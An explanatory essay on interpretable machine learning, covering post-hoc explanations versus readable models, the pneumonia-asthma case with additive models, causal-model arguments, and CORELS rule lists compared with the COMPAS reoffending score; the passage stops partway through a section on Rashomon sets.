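# Interpretable machine learning as explanation: what it provides and whether it is enough

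## Interpretable machine learning and the claim that it is not enough

Interpretable machine learning (IML) is the set of methods that let people see how a machine learning model turns its inputs into an output. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, traces IML back to the linear regressions of the early nineteenth century and dates the boom in research to around 2015. Explainable AI (XAI) is the wider aim of making AI decisions understandable to the people who need to understand them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency put 75 million dollars into twelve XAI research programmes. Researchers disagree about how much IML contributes to that aim, and in particular about whether it gives a proper answer to a person who asks why a system decided as it did.

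### One house price, explained several ways

Suppose a developer wants a program that values houses. The developer gives a learning algorithm the records of past sales, and the algorithm produces a model. Molnar's *Terminology* defines a model as the learned program that maps inputs to predictions. Here the inputs are features of the house, such as its floor area and whether it has a garden, and the prediction is its estimated price.

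Suppose a model prices a house by starting at 50,000, adding 2,000 for every square metre, and adding 15,000 for a garden. A house of 100 square metres with a garden comes to 50,000 + 200,000 + 15,000 = 265,000, which anyone can check by hand. A neural network could produce a price from the same facts, but it may do millions of multiplications in between, and no person can follow them. Such a model is called a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret, so even the simple formula would become one if a company refused to publish it.

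The formula belongs to the first of two families of IML, the inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough in form that a person can read how they work. Short rule lists and small decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) are other members. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe how to get one. Ordinary training searches for the model *f* with the smallest average error, or loss, on *n* training examples *z*. Their version adds a charge for whatever makes a model hard to read, and minimises

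(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

For a decision tree, the penalty can be the number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives its prediction. Adding a leaf is then worthwhile only if it lowers the average loss by more than C. A smaller tree can also be more accurate. On the classic benchmark Monk 2, an older algorithm that grows its tree one split at a time produced 16 leaves and got 69.44% of the test cases right, while an algorithm that optimises the whole expression produced 9 leaves and got 73.15%. This is only one dataset, and the right penalty depends on the subject. Using few features makes a model easier to understand when the data are a table of meaningful facts, but limiting a photo classifier to a few pixels would not.

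The second family keeps the black box and uses a separate method after training to explain its outputs. These explanations are called post-hoc. Many of the methods don't use the model's internals; they change the inputs and record what happens to the output. Some produce a feature attribution, a number for each input that measures how much it contributed to one output. The two best-known attribution methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule for fair shares. Other methods produce a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, if the house had been 20 square metres larger, the model would have valued it at 305,000.

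All of these are local explanations, because they concern one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. To get one, a developer can shuffle the floor areas among all the houses in the data and measure how much worse the predictions become. If they hardly change, the model relies little on floor area. A seller who disputes one valuation will mostly want a local explanation.

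The families overlap more than their definitions suggest. If the average house in the data has 80 square metres, then floor area puts the 100-square-metre house 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 above the average. As Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, this calculation gives the Shapley value for a linear model, so a readable formula and a post-hoc method can produce the same number.

In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu (2018) describe a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A readable model explains itself without distortion but may predict less well, while a post-hoc method keeps the black box's accuracy but only approximates its workings. Rudin and colleagues reject this trade-off and see no scientific evidence that readable models are generally less accurate. They illustrate the limits of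 post-hoc methods with three estate agents. One names a price and gives no reason. Another says that the price comes from the roof and the backyard, which is about as much as a saliency map (a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered to an image classifier) can offer. Only the third explains the calculation, by showing how the roofs and backyards of comparable properties led to the price.

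### A narrow and a broad sense

The two sides of the dispute use the field's name differently. Rudin and colleagues use IML to mean only "creating a predictive model that is not a black box". They leave LIME and SHAP out of their survey because an interpretable model does not need them. They also deny that IML is part of XAI, a term they reserve for attempts to explain black boxes from outside. Garouani (2025) makes the same distinction in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*.

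Most surveys define interpretable machine learning (IML) broadly. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, include both model-based and post-hoc methods, as do Du and colleagues, who treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. The definition in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) is broader still and covers any technique that yields human-understandable insight into the data, the model or its output. Critics of IML also use the term broadly. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, define a reactive explanation as one that presents a decision as a reaction to the inputs just received. They note that the literature commonly calls this level IML, and their examples include methods for explaining black boxes.

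From here on, IML is used broadly to cover both families. A reader who takes the term in the narrower sense can misapply a criticism. For example, Watson (2022) criticized "interpretable" AI, arguing, among other things, that its methods do not face severe enough tests. As the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Watson's main arguments concern post-hoc explanations. A reader who uses "interpretable" in Rudin's sense would wrongly count them against short rule lists.

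The same confusion could arise in this dispute. The objection that an explanation is unfaithful to the model applies only to post-hoc explanations, since a readable model is its own explanation. The separate objection that an explanation leaves out goals and beliefs applies equally to a rule list and a SHAP chart, because both only relate an output to its inputs.

### Interpretable for what, and to whom

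In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and that papers use the word for several aims. In Lipton's account, these aims all involve a gap between a model's score on test data and what people care about once it is in use. For example, a hiring system should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but ethics and the law are hard to express as a quantity to maximise.

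Lipton found five aims for interpretable machine learning. Trust is the vaguest. It could mean confidence that the model predicts well, which accuracy figures can provide without any explanation. If it means being comfortable handing over control, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong. The second aim is causal insight, as some researchers hope for clues about causes that they could test by experiment. The third is transferability, meaning whether the model will still work when conditions change or people game it. The fourth is informativeness. A doctor may learn something useful from a list of similar past patients even if the list reveals nothing about how the model works. The fifth is fair and ethical decision-making, for which a good accuracy score offers little assurance.

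A method that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another. A simple type of model is not always readable, either. A person cannot keep an unwieldy rule list in mind, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a list. Even a single weight can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense and to give evidence for it.

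The audience also matters. An earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, in its chapter *Interpretability*, follows Tim Miller in defining interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. The definition does not specify which human. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) addresses that question by distinguishing six roles around a machine learning system. Four of them matter most here, and a loan application shows how much their needs differ.

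- The developer (a "creator" in their scheme) wants to improve the system, and so needs a view of its internal workings as well as explanations of its outputs.
- The decision-maker ("executor") is the senior staff at the lender, who settle how a risk score becomes an offer or a refusal. They want to know whether the output is a sound basis for the decision.
- The affected person ("decision-subject") is the applicant, who may want to challenge a refusal or learn what would earn a better score.
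- The regulator ("examiner") audits the system or investigates it afterwards.

The remaining two roles are operators, who enter the data and receive the output, and data-subjects, whose records were used in training. One person can hold several roles, and it is not always obvious who holds which. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the decision-maker in a medical case is the doctor or the patient. The roles can also conflict. An explanation that tells an applicant how to get a better score may also show them how to game the lender's system. An explanation is therefore good or bad for a particular recipient, and a developer's satisfaction with it is weak evidence that an applicant would be satisfied.

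### The dispute and how to test it

Dazeley and colleagues argue that current methods help developers much as a good debugging tool does, but that the public also needs to hear about a system's goals, beliefs and social setting before people can accept and trust its decisions. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read wherever possible and stop attaching explanations to black boxes.

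Someone could accept both positions and ask for a readable model along with a fuller explanation than its rules provide. Rudin's advice is about which model to build. Dazeley and colleagues see reactive explanations as the foundation for every other kind, and want to build on them with what they call Broad-XAI, which combines several levels of explanation in a conversation.

Rudin's side of the argument is still being tested. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. It compared them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The black box reached 0.917, the readable model 0.900, and a predictor derived from SHAP explanations of the black box 0.895. The paper concludes that its results "lean the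 other way" from Rudin without settling the matter. That seems fair, though the differences are small, and a predictor that does well across a whole dataset can still misstate why a particular person got their score.

Doboszewski and Elder doubt that an explanation is always necessary. They argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method for imaging black holes as long as independent methods check its results. But they see good reasons to prefer readable models for sentencing and probation, where a model's output can affect someone's freedom.

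Four questions make it possible to judge both views on the same cases. An explanation can pass one of them and fail the next.

1. Is the explanation faithful to the model? The figure of 40,000 for floor area is exact, because the formula is there to read. A LIME figure for a neural network is an estimate from a second model.
2. Can the recipient understand it? A chart of Shapley values may be plain to the developer and mean nothing to the seller.
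3. Does it answer the question asked? A seller who asks whether the valuation was fair wants a justification: reasons why a decision was right or permissible. An account of how the model produced the number, however accurate, answers something else.
4. Can the recipient act on it or contest the decision? Lipton, with the European debate about a right to explanation in view, set a demanding standard here. The explanation must rest on claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do. The house formula meets the first half, since the seller can measure the rooms. If the file records 100 square metres and the tape shows 110, the valuation is 20,000 too low. Whether anyone will correct it depends on the company.

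## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. Home treatment costs less than hospital care and can be safer for low-risk patients. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the records they used, which covered 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. Each record held 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, temperature and blood test results, and noted whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

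One of the eight was a set of if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) built it with two programs, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The first generated a large number of candidate rules, and the second picked the subset with the lowest weighted total of errors, counting a death among "low risk" patients as many times worse than a false alarm. With a weight of 30 to 1, the rules rated 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of those died, which is the 1% death rate the clinicians were prepared to accept.

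On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the rule learner also found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that relied on it to send asthma patients home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

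No accuracy test on these data could have caught the problem, because the test patients had all been in hospital too. Cooper and colleagues knew about this gap and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption looks least safe for asthma patients. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be the ideal remedy, but the team rejected it as unethical.

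The project's neural network was more accurate than the rules and almost certainly contained the same pattern. The team decided not to use it on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they were worried about other problems they had no way of finding. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective without anyone knowing.

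### How an additive model works

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model (GAM), a type of readable model that statisticians introduced in the 1980s. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The x's are the patient's features. Each f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a risk score, and b₀ is the baseline score for all patients. The link function g converts this probability, p, into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can be any number, so any sum on the right converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

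The house-price formula is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line and the output needs no conversion. Logistic regression, the standard method in medical statistics, also uses straight lines, but it predicts the log-odds of an outcome. A GAM can also use curves, so it can represent a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs, which a single weight on age can't do.

Statisticians traditionally fit the curves with splines, smooth lines made of joined pieces. Caruana and colleagues found that splines smoothed away real detail in the pneumonia data, so they used small decision trees instead. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM developed at Microsoft Research, turns this approach into a standard tool. InterpretML's software documentation, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, describes the procedure. All the curves start flat. The algorithm uses the first feature alone to fit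 a small tree to the remaining errors, then adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It does the same for each of the other features in turn and repeats the whole cycle many times. Because each step is tiny, the order of the features hardly matters. When two features carry similar information, such as two blood tests of kidney function, their shared effect tends to be split between their curves.

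The algorithm repeats all this on different random samples of the patients and averages the curves, a technique called bagging. The spread between the samples gives only a rough error bar for each curve, because a proper confidence interval would require knowing how the algorithm behaves as the amount of data grows. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) notes that nobody has worked this out for most boosting algorithms, including EBMs.

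Finally, the algorithm shifts every curve so that its average over the training data is zero. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies EBMs to ground movement, shows why this is necessary. Without centring, adding 0.1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 0.1 from the whole temperature curve would change both graphs but leave every prediction the same. Centring selects one version of the curves. It also lets an editor delete a curve without changing the average prediction.

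A doctor can read the pneumonia model one graph at a time. The age curve sits at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. It jumps slightly at 67, and Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement and a change of health insurance might explain this. The heart-rate curve looked so strange that they checked the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120, because the database stored every normal or missing value as zero.

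Some effects depend on two features at once. After fitting the single curves, the algorithm ranks all pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and adds the best ones as terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). The pneumonia model has 46 features and uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. Each pair can be read as a heat map. The one for age and cancer shows that the youngest patients are at the highest risk among those with cancer, while risk rises with age among the rest. The model was slightly more accurate than the black-box models in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.849 for the best of them.

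### From risk scores to a probability

An imaginary patient is 82 and has fast breathing, raised blood urea and a history of asthma. The baseline of −2.197 is the log-odds of a 10% risk, and the score for age comes from the published curve. The scores for breathing, urea and asthma are illustrative, and all remaining features are assumed to add nothing.

| Term | Score | Running total (log-odds) | Probability of death |
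|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | −1.997 | 12.0% |
| Fast breathing | +0.50 | −1.497 | 18.3% |
| Raised urea | +0.30 | −1.197 | 23.2% |
| Asthma | −0.30 | −1.497 | 18.3% |

The last column comes from p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). For the final row, this is 1 / (1 + e^1.497) = 1 / 5.468, or 18.3%.

A given score always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but its effect on the probability depends on the patient's other scores. Asthma multiplies this patient's odds of dying by e^(−0.30), or 0.74, which lowers the risk by 4.9 percentage points. For someone who would otherwise be at 50%, the same −0.30 lowers it by 7.4 points. If a hospital sent home everyone below 20% (a much looser limit than the Pittsburgh clinicians wanted), this patient would be sent home only because of the asthma score.

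As with the house-price formula, this account of the calculation is exact.

### Repairing the asthma term

The new model also contained the old pattern, shown in a graph where asthma lowered risk. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs. An editor can delete the asthma term, which returns the imaginary patient's risk to 23.2%, or a doctor can redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. With a score of +0.30 for asthma, the patient's risk would be 29.0%.

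The hospitals' records contain no asthma patients treated at home, so they can't show whether +0.30 is the right number. The figure has to come from medical judgement. Deleting the term is also a choice, because it sets the score to zero and so treats asthma as irrelevant.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, advises against fixing the model by removing the asthma column from the data and retraining. Other features, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, are correlated with asthma, and their curves in a retrained model could take over part of asthma's effect. It is better to keep the feature, so that the effect collects in one visible place, and then edit it there.

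Recent methods let experts intervene earlier, during training. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, present a GAM that accepts constraints, such as that a curve may only rise, and report a modest loss of accuracy when these are applied selectively. A doctor could use such a constraint to stop the model from lowering a patient's predicted risk because of asthma. But someone has to know beforehand which constraint to impose, and the Pittsburgh team learned about the asthma problem only by reading the rules.

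The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits these terms. This is the best evidence for readable models, because the GAM displayed all its terms, while the rule learner had exposed only one dangerous pattern, and that by luck.

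### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The graph shows exactly why a patient got a low score. It does not show why pneumonia patients with asthma die less often, which depends on hospitals and lungs rather than on the model's formula. The decision to send a patient home depends on what would happen to that patient without hospital care, which the graph does not show either.

The doctors answered the second question from experience. None of the model's 46 features records how intensively the hospital treated the patient, so the model could not be used to check their answer. The 2015 paper presents their explanation as established fact. But in Caruana's 2017 retelling, the doctors thought the pattern was "probably" real and that asthma patients "probably" went straight into hospital or intensive care. They also suspected that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help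 sooner.

Later medical studies suggest that admission to intensive care may not fully explain why asthma patients died less often. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain this gap, because all the patients had been admitted. However, sepsis is a different condition from pneumonia, and only 125 of the patients had stable asthma. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* also found lower hospital mortality among women who had asthma as well as chronic lung disease. It gives selection bias and milder pneumonia at admission as possible reasons.

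The asthma graph would look the same under either explanation, but how to repair the model depends on which one is right. If intensive care was saving asthma patients, sending them home could kill them. Some might have done well at home, though, if hospitals were admitting them with milder pneumonia.

Whether the term is a fault also depends on what the model is for. The term becomes dangerous only when somebody uses the prediction to change the treatment. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want to keep the term, because the insurer needs to know how many patients will die under the treatment they actually get.

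This distinction is easy to forget when a graph looks like a finding about nature. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves rest on correlation and that some would change if they retrained the model with other features added or removed. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a February 2024 software release switched on new default training settings that can also alter the learned graphs.

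In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) trained EBMs to predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. In the first model, sex was the fourth most important feature, with an average score of 0.44. They then searched for settings that would also narrow the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to be high earners. In the new model, sex ranked tenth, with an average score of 0.14, while the AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. Each model's graph shows exactly how that model uses sex, but at most one of the graphs can describe how much sex matters to income, and perhaps neither does. They didn't make the same adjustment to a heart-disease model because sex is medically relevant there, a decision that, as with asthma, required knowledge of the subject.

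*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses EBMs, also cautions that an expert may be unable to justify a transparent model's explanations from knowledge of the field. *BAM* (2026) argues that freely shaped curves can be hard to interpret and restricts each one to a compact formula, which is easier to understand but is still fitted to correlations.

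### Karimi's case for causal models

In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues from problems like these that researchers can't agree on what makes an explanation good because they neglect the system's causal model, which would settle the matter. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two concern the data (what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them), two concern the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two concern a decision (why this one, and why it would differ if the input had been different).

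The causal model takes the form of a structural causal model, written ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. V is the set of variables to be explained, such as treatment and death. U contains background factors from outside the system, and P(U) says how probable their values are. F holds one equation for each variable in V, which computes it from its direct causes and the background factors. For pneumonia, a toy version might be

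treatment = f₁(asthma, severity, u₁)

death = f₂(asthma, severity, treatment, u₂)

The GAM estimates P(death | asthma), the death rate among asthma patients under the treatment they usually receive. A doctor considering sending an asthma patient home needs P(death | asthma, do(treatment = home)), where "do" means that someone sets the treatment from outside, overriding the first equation. We could calculate this probability from the two equations, but without them the GAM's estimate is no guide to it.

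Karimi makes two formal claims. The first, sufficiency, is that anyone with the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely. This assumes that causes never run in a circle, that no unmeasured factor influences several variables at once, and that the background factors are well defined. The second, necessity, is that a model that differs from the true one in even one equation, or in the probabilities of the background factors, will give a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. The proof also assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the questions.

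Both results follow quickly from their premises. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the true model must provide it. The assumption behind the necessity claim nearly states the conclusion. Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and replies that the theorems set an ideal to measure methods against, much as statisticians compare classifiers with a best possible classifier that nobody has. That is a reasonable defence of the ideal, but it doesn't show that every explanation needs the full causal model, because a rival that fails one of the six questions may still answer the rest correctly.

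The causal model also does not always describe the same system. In the theorems, it describes the process that generated the data. Elsewhere, Karimi uses a causal model of the program itself to answer questions about the program's internals. For a GAM, that second model is the formula, which everyone can read. Anyone can work out from it, without knowing medicine, that changing asthma from yes to no raises the imaginary patient's log-odds by exactly 0.30.

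So a person checking a model for faults can learn a lot from the model's behaviour alone. An odd-looking graph revealed the gap in the heart-rate data without any theory of how heart rate affects pneumonia. Karimi concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough when the aim is "merely to detect patterns, biases, or anomalies". The asthma case fits this only partly. The rule was enough to raise suspicion, but to call it a fault the doctors had to know that asthma is dangerous and that hospitals treat it aggressively. That is causal knowledge, though it is rough and partial and far short of a full set of equations.

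Karimi's argument is stronger when somebody wants to act on a prediction, but the causal knowledge this requires is hard to get from data. Algorithms that infer causes from data often can't choose between several causal graphs that fit equally well, and they usually have to assume that no common cause is missing. The pneumonia data also leave out the treatment that patients received.

### Readable models on a causal graph

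*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) proposes a way to combine the two approaches. The method starts with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, then fits a separate readable model, such as a GAM, for each variable, using only its direct causes as inputs. To predict the effects of an intervention, the user sets one variable by hand and recalculates the variables downstream of it.

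Zapata Gonzalez tested this on a simulated factory in which batch size affects both energy use and the number of workers, while the number of workers has no effect on energy use. Ordinary models, including the readable ones, still gave the number of workers a lot of weight, so a manager who read the ordinary GAM's graphs correctly would have been misled about the factory. The misplaced weight did little harm on normal test data, where the average error was 259 units of energy for the ordinary GAM and 173 for the causal one. When Zapata Gonzalez had the models predict how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units, the average error rose to 16,522 for the ordinary GAM and 656 for the causal one.

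The advantage was much smaller on four benchmark datasets that other researchers had designed. The GAM's typical error on the what-if questions fell only from 1.12 to 1.05 on a standardised scale, while its error on ordinary predictions was about 0.19. The causal models had the correct graph in all these tests, and Zapata Gonzalez did not examine what happens when the graph is wrong.

A doctor could quickly draw a plausible graph for pneumonia, with arrows from asthma to treatment and from both to death. Fitting it would require records of how each patient was treated, including patients who stayed at home. Cooper and colleagues planned to predict how a patient would fare in hospital and at home, using such data from a study that followed pneumonia patients in both settings.

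## Short rule lists in place of a secret reoffending score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges across the United States have used it in decisions about bail and parole. It combines more than 130 factors into a score from 1 to 10. Many of the factors come from a questionnaire, with items such as "How often do you have barely enough money to get by?" The program's maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), does not publish the formula.

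COMPAS is a black box because the company behind it keeps the formula secret, whereas the Pittsburgh neural network was one because nobody could follow its arithmetic. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company released it.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) tested whether courts need the secret formula to predict reoffending. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), learned a list of rules that fits on an index card and predicts reoffending about as well as the formula. This result is the strongest case for the view that a readable model can be a sufficient explanation.

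### Three rules from Florida

The data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which used them in 2016 to argue that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. They cover people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Angelino and colleagues kept the 6,907 complete records and counted people as reoffending if they faced a new criminal charge within two years, as 46% did. One of the lists CORELS learned has three rules and a default:

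1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences meets the condition in rule 2, so the list predicts a new charge. At 24, with the same record, that person would meet none of the conditions, and the list would predict no new charge.

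To compare their rule lists with COMPAS, Angelino and colleagues treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. They divided the records into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after training a rule list on the other nine. The rule lists, which differed slightly between rounds, were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. Both figures varied by almost two percentage points between rounds, so the two methods were about equally accurate. Both were only modestly more accurate than predicting "no new charge" for everybody, which would be right 54% of the time.

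Eight other learning algorithms, including random forests (large collections of decision trees), did no better. When the researchers restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, it returned the same two rules in every round: predict a new charge for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. These rules were again about as accurate as COMPAS.

A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. If errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, for a survey with 130 answers, compared with 3% for a list that uses three facts.

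### How CORELS proves that a list is optimal

Most rule-learning programs are greedy: they add whichever rule helps most at that moment. If the finished list predicts badly, nobody can tell whether a better one exists. CORELS removes this doubt by finding the list *d* with the lowest possible value of

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK

Here ℓ(d) is the fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong, and K is the number of rules. Each rule adds a fixed penalty, λ, as each leaf did for the Monk 2 tree. For the Florida data, the researchers set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 31 of the 6,217 training cases.

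CORELS starts from about 122 candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These can form about 1.8 million three-rule lists and 211 million four-rule lists. To avoid checking them all, CORELS uses branch-and-bound, a search technique that discards whole groups of lists at once. It builds each list from the top. The first rule that fits a person decides that person's prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. The errors made by the opening rules, plus λ for each of those rules, are therefore a lower bound on the objective for every list that begins with them.

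Suppose there are 1,000 defendants and the best list so far has three rules and makes 330 errors. Its objective is 0.330 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.345. CORELS then considers lists that open with a rule that covers 700 people and misclassifies 341 of them. Even if such a list got the other 300 people right without adding a rule, its objective would be at least 0.341 + 0.005 = 0.346. CORELS can therefore skip every list that opens with this rule, including 14,520 three-rule lists and 1.7 million four-rule lists.

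Other theorems shrink the search further. An optimal list never contains a rule that applies to less than 0.5% of the cases, because deleting it would reduce the penalty by 0.005 and raise the error rate by less than that. If several lists use the same conditions in different orders and cover the same people, CORELS keeps only the most accurate one.

The search ends when CORELS has examined or ruled out every list. Rudin reports that this took less than a minute on the Florida data. Most of the search time goes into proving that no list is better than the best one found. On a set of New York police-stop records, with λ at 0.01, CORELS typically found the best list within a hundredth of a second but needed about 70 seconds to prove it was the best.

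The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and lists built from the candidate conditions. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on future defendants, and a different kind of model might do better.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin, who helped to design CORELS, draws on this case and others for a general argument:

- A post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere.
- On structured data with meaningful features, readable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
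- For high-stakes decisions, the burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants to deploy a black box.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is that an explanation matching the black box in every case would itself be a readable model that does the same job, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and a defendant cannot know which group they belong to.

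A model can match COMPAS scores without showing how COMPAS calculates them. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race contributed to the model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that imitates COMPAS could use race even if COMPAS does not. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct the formula. They concluded that the score seems to depend nonlinearly on age, which contradicts the company's documentation, but they could offer this only as a conjecture.

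This argument works for explanations that try to reproduce a whole model, but it is too strong for more limited ones. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan" can be exactly true of a black box, and anyone with access to the model can check it. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would alter the decision may differ from one person to the next, and that such statements don't help anyone combine the score with facts outside the database. These limits are real, but they make the statements incomplete rather than false.

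Selbæk and Hammer, in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much is lost when an explanation is used in place of the model. For SHAP and LIME separately, they averaged the scores into one curve per feature, added up the curves, and compared the totals with the black box's predictions. Across 13 real datasets, the SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in those predictions and the LIME curves for 54%. Part of the loss comes from the averaging, since the SHAP scores for a single case add up exactly to its prediction. Still, a person who read only the curves would often misjudge what the black box would predict.

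Rudin proposes two ways to shift the burden of proof. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under either, Equivant would have had to compare the accuracy of its score with that of an interpretable model such as the three-rule list.

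Both have drawbacks, which Rudin acknowledges. Nobody can charge much for each use of a list that fits on a card, so a strict rule applied too broadly might drive companies away. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum instead. Readable models also take more expertise and computing time to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise for small models take significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that this time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

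The argument depends more on accuracy than on the flaws of explanations. A court might reasonably accept an imperfect explanation of a score that was far more accurate than readable models. But when a readable model is just as accurate, even a nearly perfect explanation of the score adds little.

### Why a simple and accurate model often exists

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman noted that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

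{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the family of models under consideration, L is the loss on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is a small margin. If the best model gets 33% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the family that gets at most 34% wrong.

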